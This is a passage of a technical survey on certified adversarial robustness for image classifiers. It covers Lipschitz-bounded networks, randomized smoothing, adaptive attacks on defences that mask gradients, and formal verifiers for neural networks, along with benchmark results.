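3. The gap was at least m(x) to begin with, so it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below r. This holds for every class c, so y keeps the highest score.

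Suppose the two highest scores are 1.0 and 0.5 and L is 1. The margin is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. At worst, an input change of that length lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the other by 0.25, so they tie at 0.75.

If the last layer is linear, Tsuzuku and colleagues can often get a better bound by replacing √2 × L with L′ × ‖w_y − w_c‖, where L′ is the constant of the earlier layers and w_y and w_c are the last layer's weights for the two classes. The new bound is never worse, and it is better when the two sets of weights are similar.

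The constant needs to be computed only once, after training, so certifying a new image takes one forward pass. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. An earlier method that computes a relaxation for each image took 2,516 seconds on the same architecture. The guarantee is a proof if the program computes L correctly, which it does not always do.

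A certificate guarantees only that a prediction won't change within a given radius, so a wrong prediction can have a large certified radius too. The Lipschitz bound can also leave many images unresolved. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, Leino and colleagues certified 58.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, while 69.2% survived PGD. A verifier or a better attack would have to determine whether the network is robust on the 10.8% that survived PGD but weren't certified.

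The certificate is nearly useless on an ordinary network. Leino and colleagues computed a product bound of 12 million for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 15.8 for their own. The true constant of their network was at least 11.0, so its bound was at most 44% too high. A large margin doesn't help much if the constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image where an ordinary network's margin is 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

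### Building the bound into the layers

A network made of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz by the composition rule. Orthogonal weight matrices are the natural choice for these layers, but the Parseval penalty makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal.

One way to get such weights is parameterization. Training adjusts a matrix θ of free numbers, and a fixed formula turns θ into weights that satisfy the constraint whatever θ is. The Cayley map is a good example. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed, and then computes

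W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The transpose of I − A is I + A, and the two matrices commute, so WᵀW = I. For θ with rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1), A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W is the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Luo and colleagues point out that the map cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a mirror reflection or a half-turn in the plane.

The Cayley map needs a matrix inverse. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid the inverse by only requiring a norm of at most 1. They compute WᵀW, sum the absolute values in each row, and divide each column of W by the square root of the matching sum. If W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, and the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41. This layer satisfies the bound but shrinks inputs in one direction by more than half.

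SLL, short for SDP-based Lipschitz layers, applies a similar idea to residual connections. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) gives the layer as

x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix of row totals like those in AOL, with some extra trainable scaling. The general rule for residual connections would allow a constant of up to 3 here. But the layer subtracts its second term, and T is large enough that the derivative of W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b) always has eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The derivative of the whole layer therefore has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and the constant is at most 1.

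Applying the Cayley map to a convolution takes more work. One can use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into a small matrix for each frequency, then apply the map to each matrix. The network then has to compute Fourier transforms in every such layer, even after training.

The alternative to parameterization is to start with orthogonal weights and have the optimizer keep them orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would make W non-orthogonal, so the optimizer keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the set of orthogonal matrices. It then multiplies W by the exponential of a small matrix that, like A above, changes sign when transposed. That exponential is orthogonal, so the new W is too. In two dimensions, each step turns W by a small angle. Brau and colleagues know of no version of this method that works directly on convolution kernels.

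### Why ReLU wastes part of the bound

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 must be linear if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. The same holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each unit separately and never decreases. The layers can't increase the gradient's norm as it passes backward, and every ReLU that is off removes part of the gradient. A ReLU preserves the whole gradient only if it is always on, and then it adds no nonlinearity.

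Large margins require scores that change about as fast as the Lipschitz bound allows. ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights can fall short of this, as the absolute value function shows. A ReLU network can compute |x| as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), but both weight matrices then have norm √2. Scaling them down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which would halve every certified radius.

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two, so it outputs the larger value of each pair followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. To compute |x|, a MaxMin network maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and divides their difference by √2. The output is exactly |x|, and both weight matrices have norm 1.

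In their experiments, a ReLU network on MNIST with a Lipschitz bound of 10 only reached a slope of about 8, while the GroupSort network came closer to the limit. They also trained three-layer networks to reproduce a cone of slope 1 in 128 dimensions, where a perfect result scores 1. ReLU scored 0.51, MaxMin 0.87, and sorting the whole layer at once 1.00.

Residual layers avoid the problem differently. An SLL layer with one unit can compute x − 2 max(x, 0), which equals −|x| and so has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, even though the layer uses ReLU. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Anil and colleagues had proved the same for GroupSort, but only for weights bounded in the ∞-norm, and left the spectral-norm case open. Brau and colleagues consider the question still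 unsettled for functions with several outputs, which classifiers need.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

Training has to enlarge the margins as well as bound the Lipschitz constant, L. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 × L × c to every wrong class's score before computing the loss, where c is the desired radius. If the correct class scores 1.0, a wrong class scores 0.5, L = 1 and c = 0.5, the wrong score becomes 1.207. The image then counts as misclassified during training until the margin between the original scores exceeds 0.707.

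On a small MNIST network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. That is slightly more than 0.97, the median length of the adversarial changes that an attack found on the ordinary network.

Their test on house-number photographs also suggests that weight penalties alone do little for robustness. Under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 55.1% with Lipschitz-margin training, 20.4% with the spectral norm penalty, 17.9% for a Parseval network and 21.0% with plain weight decay. Standard accuracy was about two points lower with Lipschitz-margin training. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the penalties' weak results to their failure to enlarge margins and to batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers and can undo the effect of smaller weights.

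Many losses also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the cross-entropy. *LiST* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to rescaling the Lipschitz constant. The rescaling alone doesn't change any prediction or certified radius, but it changes which images influence training most. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce standard accuracy.

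GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, makes certification part of classification. It adds an extra "abstain" class to the output, with the score

highest other score + √2 × L × ε.

An attack within ε can close the gap only if the top score is no higher than the abstain score. With scores of 1.0 and 0.5 and L = 1, the abstain score is 0.924 at ε = 0.3, so the network gives a certified prediction. At ε = 0.4 the abstain score is 1.066 and the network abstains. During training, "abstain" is never the correct label, so ordinary cross-entropy penalizes every image that the network can't certify. Since L is the global constant, steepness anywhere in the network raises the abstain score, and therefore the loss, for every image, so training tends to reduce it.

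Leino and colleagues proved that if local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points, another classifier exists that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with its global constant. This classifier's score grows steadily with distance from the boundary between differently labelled points, so it is equally steep everywhere. Earlier researchers had doubted that a global constant could be good enough, because the local constant around an image is often far smaller. Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find such a classifier.

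A later loss, EMMA, sets the required gap for each image according to its runner-up class, so training works mainly against the class closest to overtaking the correct one.

### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, combined most of these ideas in 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. They dropped convolutions so that every weight matrix could be a square orthogonal one, trained along the set of orthogonal matrices. Each block does the following to a grid of locations, where every location holds a list of numbers called channels:

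1. Add a learned number to each location, so that the network can tell locations apart.
2. Multiply each location's channels by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one location to the left, and a sixteenth each to the right, up and down. The other three quarters stay in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix, and add a bias.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

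None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. At the end, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all locations, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

The shifts combine information from neighbouring locations, as convolutions normally do. Hu and colleagues justify them with a theorem that a one-channel convolution with a small kernel and wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if the kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

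Computing an exact matrix exponential at every training step would be too slow, so the optimizer uses the first few terms of its power series. These are usually enough because the steps are small. For the smallest steps, it uses I + Δ + Δ²/2, where Δ is the matrix for that step. The approximation errors build up, so once per pass through the data the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

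The comparison networks in the table include LiResNet, a residual network trained with EMMA, and BRONet, a 2025 convolutional network with orthogonal layers. The last three columns give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
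| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
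| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, LipNeXt leads at the two smaller radii, but AOL and SLL are both ahead of it at 108/255. Hu and colleagues mention only AOL as an exception. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255, which they attribute to robust overfitting. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt, which has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet, beats it by 3.4 points at the smallest radius and by about one point at the others.

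These radii are small. A change of ℓ2 length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about two thirds of one step on the usual 0–255 scale. Even 108/255, or 0.42, is below the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for attacks.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Standard, for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Standard, for 1 | Certified at 1 |
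|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, certified accuracy rises by 8.2 points and standard accuracy more than doubles. At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet with 86 million parameters, though only BRONet used generated images.

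Certified accuracy increases with network size, but slowly. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide, with about 16 times as many weights, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 blocks made no difference. As of late 2026, no later 1-Lipschitz network seems to have beaten these results.

### Smoothing with random noise

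Randomized smoothing gets a Lipschitz bound for any classifier, however steep, by averaging its predictions over random noise. Given a classifier f and a noise level σ, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often when one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact guarantee. If f assigns a share p of the noisy copies to the top class, and p is above one half, the prediction of g cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

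R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9), for example, is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. (If one also knows the runner-up's share, a slightly more general formula can give a larger radius.)

The proof looks for the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that assign a share p of the noisy copies of x to the top class, which one loses the most when x moves by δ? It is the one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its share is

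Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. Every other classifier keeps at least that share.

The same formula shows that Φ⁻¹ of the share changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, whatever f is. Brau and colleagues use this to derive Cohen and colleagues' radius as another margin certificate. More noise lowers the constant but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy.

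For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p that is correct with probability 99.9%. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and Hu and colleagues argue that this rules out smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute. Sampling also limits the radius R to about 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit for p is only 0.99993.

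Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with smoothing, so they certified only 500. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, using 100 noisy copies of the picture. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues needed more than ten hours to certify the test set with smoothing, compared with 0.4 seconds for their own method. Smoothing also certifies only the smoothed classifier g, so it gives no guarantee for the original network f deployed without the noise.

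Smoothing's higher certified accuracy partly makes up for this. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 19% at 2, using an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. At radius 1, that is nearly 15 points more than the largest LipNeXt reached seven years later. Their sample of 500 pictures leaves a few points of uncertainty, which is too little to explain the gap. An ordinary network can use all its capacity to recognize noisy pictures because, unlike a 1-Lipschitz network, it doesn't have to satisfy a constraint in every layer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also finds that smoothing scales to larger networks and datasets than verifiers do, with better certified accuracy.

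Recent work mostly tries to reduce the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network and certifies nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the class probabilities, then adjusts the estimates to make the radii conservative. Starting from the 2019 speed, a tenfold speedup would still leave certification at about 11 seconds per ImageNet picture, while a 1-Lipschitz network needs a single forward pass.

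### Why the guarantees are strongest for ℓ2

The margin certificate works for any norm. In ℓ∞, each score can move by up to L × ε, so the margin has to exceed 2 × L × ε. Anil and colleagues print the condition as L × ε/2, which is a quarter of the correct value. The difficulty is keeping L both small and accurate.

Rotations and reflections preserve the ℓ2 norm, so a network restricted to norm-preserving layers can still learn from a wide range of matrices. Only matrices that reorder coordinates and flip signs preserve the ℓ∞ norm. The rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) can increase the ℓ∞ norm by a factor of 1.4. For ten such layers, the product bound is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, but the ten rotations combine into a single rotation, which can increase the norm by a factor of at most √2. Leino and colleagues also found the product bound loose in ℓ∞ and worked only with ℓ2.

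Smoothing with Gaussian noise also suits the ℓ2 norm, because the noise is spread equally in every direction. Cohen and colleagues proved that if we know only the class probabilities under this noise, the changes we can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball. For any change outside that ball, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its prediction.

Any ℓ2 certificate can be converted to an ℓ∞ certificate, because changing each of the d input values by at most ε produces a change of ℓ2 length at most ε√d. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this conversion gave state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates for smoothing. But for CIFAR-10 it divides the radius by √3072, or about 55, so the largest radius in the LipNeXt table, 108/255, becomes an ℓ∞ budget of 1.95/255. The best LipNeXt certified 55.8% of the images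 at that radius, with the help of generated images. Melis and colleagues certified 65.08% at the slightly larger budget of 2/255, using a network trained for ℓ∞ and a verifier. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest one in the table, so a built-in ℓ2 bound does not yet replace a verifier for ℓ∞ changes of that size.

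## What does a verifier prove that attacks cannot?

Researchers can test a trained network against ℓ∞ perturbations of the usual size by attacking it or by running a verifier. If one attack fails, another may still succeed. Since 2018, researchers have broken many published defences that had withstood earlier attacks.

### Defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. None came with a proof, but all claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples existed within the budget but following the gradient did not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, without exceeding the budgets in the original papers. Four fell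 to 0% accuracy. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The seven defences masked gradients in three ways, and each has a remedy:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. For instance, a defence may round pixel values to a few levels before classifying the image. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient gets through. The remedy is to run the real defence forwards but to compute the gradient as if the rounding step had left the image unchanged. This works because the rounded image is close to the original.
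- Stochastic gradients come from random components, such as a random resizing of the image. The gradient for one random draw may be misleading, so the attack averages over many draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. The attack rewrites the input in terms of other variables whose gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

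Adaptive attacks are designed for one particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all 13 of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the share of all defences that would fail, but they did not drop any after seeing the results.

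The attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to the new one. Others had maximized a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have ended at an image the network still classified correctly. One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input alters which values are kept, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts the network's output even a short distance away.

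### What AutoAttack can and cannot show

AutoAttack fixes every setting in advance, so nobody can choose a weak attack by accident. It also combines four attacks. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the four failed badly, but at least one always worked. Even attacks with similar success rates often succeeded on different images, so running all four exposes more errors than running only the best one.

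A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they examined. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench allows for this by listing the best known accuracy of each defence next to its AutoAttack figure. For MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, the two figures differ by about two percentage points.

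Gradient masking still occurs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marks on ballots that became so confident during training that rounding errors left some of them with zero gradients. This disrupted APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove any adversarial perturbation. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against attacks that used substitute gradients or none. Two others, which produced more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under the same attacks.

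Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

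Each of the five signs means the attack is performing badly. Researchers came to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masked gradients produce none of them.

Failed attacks cannot prove that a network is robust, because there are too many possible images to try. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to eight whole steps in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. A verifier can cover all of them, and every value in between, by reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once.

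### Stating the property

Verification starts with a precise statement of what one wants to prove. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) treats the network as a program without loops and splits the statement into a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For a photograph of a car and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the precondition gives each pixel value a permitted interval, and the postcondition is that "car" has the highest score. In terms of the margin m, the claim is

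m(x + δ) > 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A verifier looks for a permitted input that violates the postcondition. Any such input it finds is an adversarial example. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the postcondition holds for every permitted input.

A sound verifier never proves a false claim, and a complete verifier always determines whether an image is robust if it has enough time. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that answers "unknown" for every image is sound but useless. Answering "robust" for every image would never miss a robust one, but it would prove nothing.

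### Exact solvers and NP-completeness

An exact solver represents the whole network as a set of constraints. Weighted sums are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and x is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0. Add a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u × z, y ≤ x − l × (1 − z).

The constraints force y = x when z = 1, so the unit is on, and y = 0 when z = 0, so it is off. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver can search for values that satisfy all the constraints and give some wrong class a score at least as high as the correct class's. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers such as Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, combine logical reasoning about the on-off choices with arithmetic. Both kinds of solver are complete but slow down badly as networks grow,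 because K undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^K on-off patterns.

Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample with one forward pass, but no known algorithm can find one or rule one out in reasonable time for every network.

One can see why by writing a logic puzzle as a network. In 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, one asks whether true-false values exist that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Let 0 stand for false and 1 for true. The unit

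ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. If the network subtracts the outputs of all such units from 1, the result reaches 1 only when every clause is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, so a second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if each one is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is 0 would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

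*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, which tests verifiers on problems with known answers and up to 100 variables.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and most image networks do not encode logic problems. When the perturbation budget is small, many ReLUs stay on or stay off for every permitted input. A verifier can treat these stable units as linear, so the difficulty comes mainly from the unstable ones. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network to have more unstable units while computing exactly the same function, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

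### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A relaxation saves time by computing a range that certainly contains the network's output but may be wider than necessary. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the relaxation that needs the least computation. It starts with the permitted interval for each input and calculates new intervals layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the upper bound uses the top of an input's interval where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative, and the lower bound does the reverse. A ReLU changes any negative end of an interval to zero.

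Take the network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

and the claim that y stays below 1.5. The claim is true, because y is just the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. IBP gives the range [−1, 1] for both x and −x, so each ReLU has the range [0, 1] and the sum has the range [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so the proof fails. IBP has added the two maxima although one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1.

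Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. The second ReLU is always off for x between 0 and 1, and the first is always off for x between −1 and 0, so y is at most 1 in each half. Since the two halves cover every input, this proves the claim.

A linear relaxation can avoid the split because it bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a ReLU's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is never above the line

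u × (x − l) / (u − l)

and never below the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the upper bound is exactly 1. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods, pass such lines through the whole network. The best slope α differs from unit to unit, so a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent until the final bound is as tight as it can make it.

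Linear bounds can still be too loose. Take

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2. IBP gives 4. In the linear relaxation, each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2,

which can be as high as 3. An incomplete verifier, which stops at this point, could not prove that y stays below 2.5.

### Branch and bound

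A branch-and-bound verifier uses a cheap relaxation first and splits the problem only where the bound is too loose. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, describe the procedure for ReLU networks:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the problem is solved.
2. If it is negative, take the input that the relaxation suggests as a counterexample and run the real network on it. If the prediction changes, stop, because the claim is false.
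3. If the prediction doesn't change, the relaxation has raised a false alarm. Choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off.
4. Repeat for each case until every one has a proof or a real counterexample turns up.

The claim that y stays below 2.5 takes five bounds:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No ReLU fixed | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | Split |
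| First ReLU off | (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| First ReLU on | x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 3 | Split |
| First on, second off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | Proved |
| Both on | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Proved |

The process must end, because a network with every ReLU fixed is linear and a linear program can check it exactly. But 30 unstable ReLUs allow more than a billion cases, so finishing in a practical amount of time depends on proving most branches early. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the searches of a leading verifier on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and reported tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 cases.

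For a network with few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead, as in the example with x = 0. This is infeasible for images, since halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Much recent research concerns which cases to examine and when. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bound nearly always improves with each split, so their method jumps several splits ahead and backtracks if it has gone too far. This cut the average time by 17% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues examine the cases most likely to contain a counterexample first and report speedups of up to 80 times on CIFAR-10. The gains are largest when the claim is false, which makes sense because one counterexample ends the search, while a proof has to cover every case whatever the order.

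### What current verifiers can handle

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organizers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It computes α-CROWN's bounds on a graphics processor, adds the on-off choices from branch and bound as constraints, and uses MILP on smaller networks. Vibecheck came second, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

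The benchmarks give an idea of the scale. For VGG-16 and the image generator, the table lists the average time limit per problem.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
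| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| Image generator with a checking network | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The largest numbers come from restricted problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, and the image generator has five inputs. The transformers use a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while the most robust ImageNet network under attack has a billion. Ladner and colleagues explain that the proposers made the transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one type of layer because transformers are hard to verify.

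Scores also don't measure the share of ordinary images that a verifier can handle. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN could already verify, to make the test harder. But its networks were trained using CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports overall results for the main track. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and made no errors. NeuralSAT settled 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. All the leading tools had come to use linear bounds with branch and bound.

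Complete verification can still take a long time. A 2026 benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, all trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. A wide CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation radius of 2/255 accounted for 1,433 of these, which together used more than 16 days of computing.

### What a proof leaves out

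A proof of local robustness applies only to the region around one chosen input. A certified accuracy of 60% on a test set suggests a similar rate for new images from the same source, but it doesn't guarantee robustness around any particular new image. A deployed system would therefore need a new proof for every image it receives.

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a broader property, global robustness, which requires that for every pair of inputs in a large region that differ by at most ε, a chosen output differs by at most δ. They give the example of a cruise control system, whose commands should not jump between similar traffic situations. A classifier's scores can satisfy this property, but its label can't, because it has to change somewhere. The verifier has to track two copies of the network at once. They do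 this by bounding the difference between matching neurons in the two copies, and their method remains incomplete even with branch and bound.

The proof also covers only the input changes that the precondition allows, so a proof for an ℓ∞ box leaves out most rotations, shadows and changes of viewpoint. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks cover other kinds of change. One passes a digit through a generative network that has learned to shear it, so the proof covers whatever that network can produce, which may differ from real shearing. Another covers camera movements in a room, but only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree.

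Like a margin certificate, a proof does not establish that the network's label is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that establishing this would require having the correct answer when the network runs, and no current method comes close to providing it. On a test image that people have labeled, a verifier can prove that the network gives their label for every input in the box.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

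Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. If a program then subtracts 100,000,000, the result is 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of additions in a large layer depends on the hardware and software, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on two machines. A margin that is barely positive in exact arithmetic may be negative on one of them. Rounding can also make a verifier's own bounds wrong, unless it always rounds them in the safe direction. PyRAT accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU, according to its developers.

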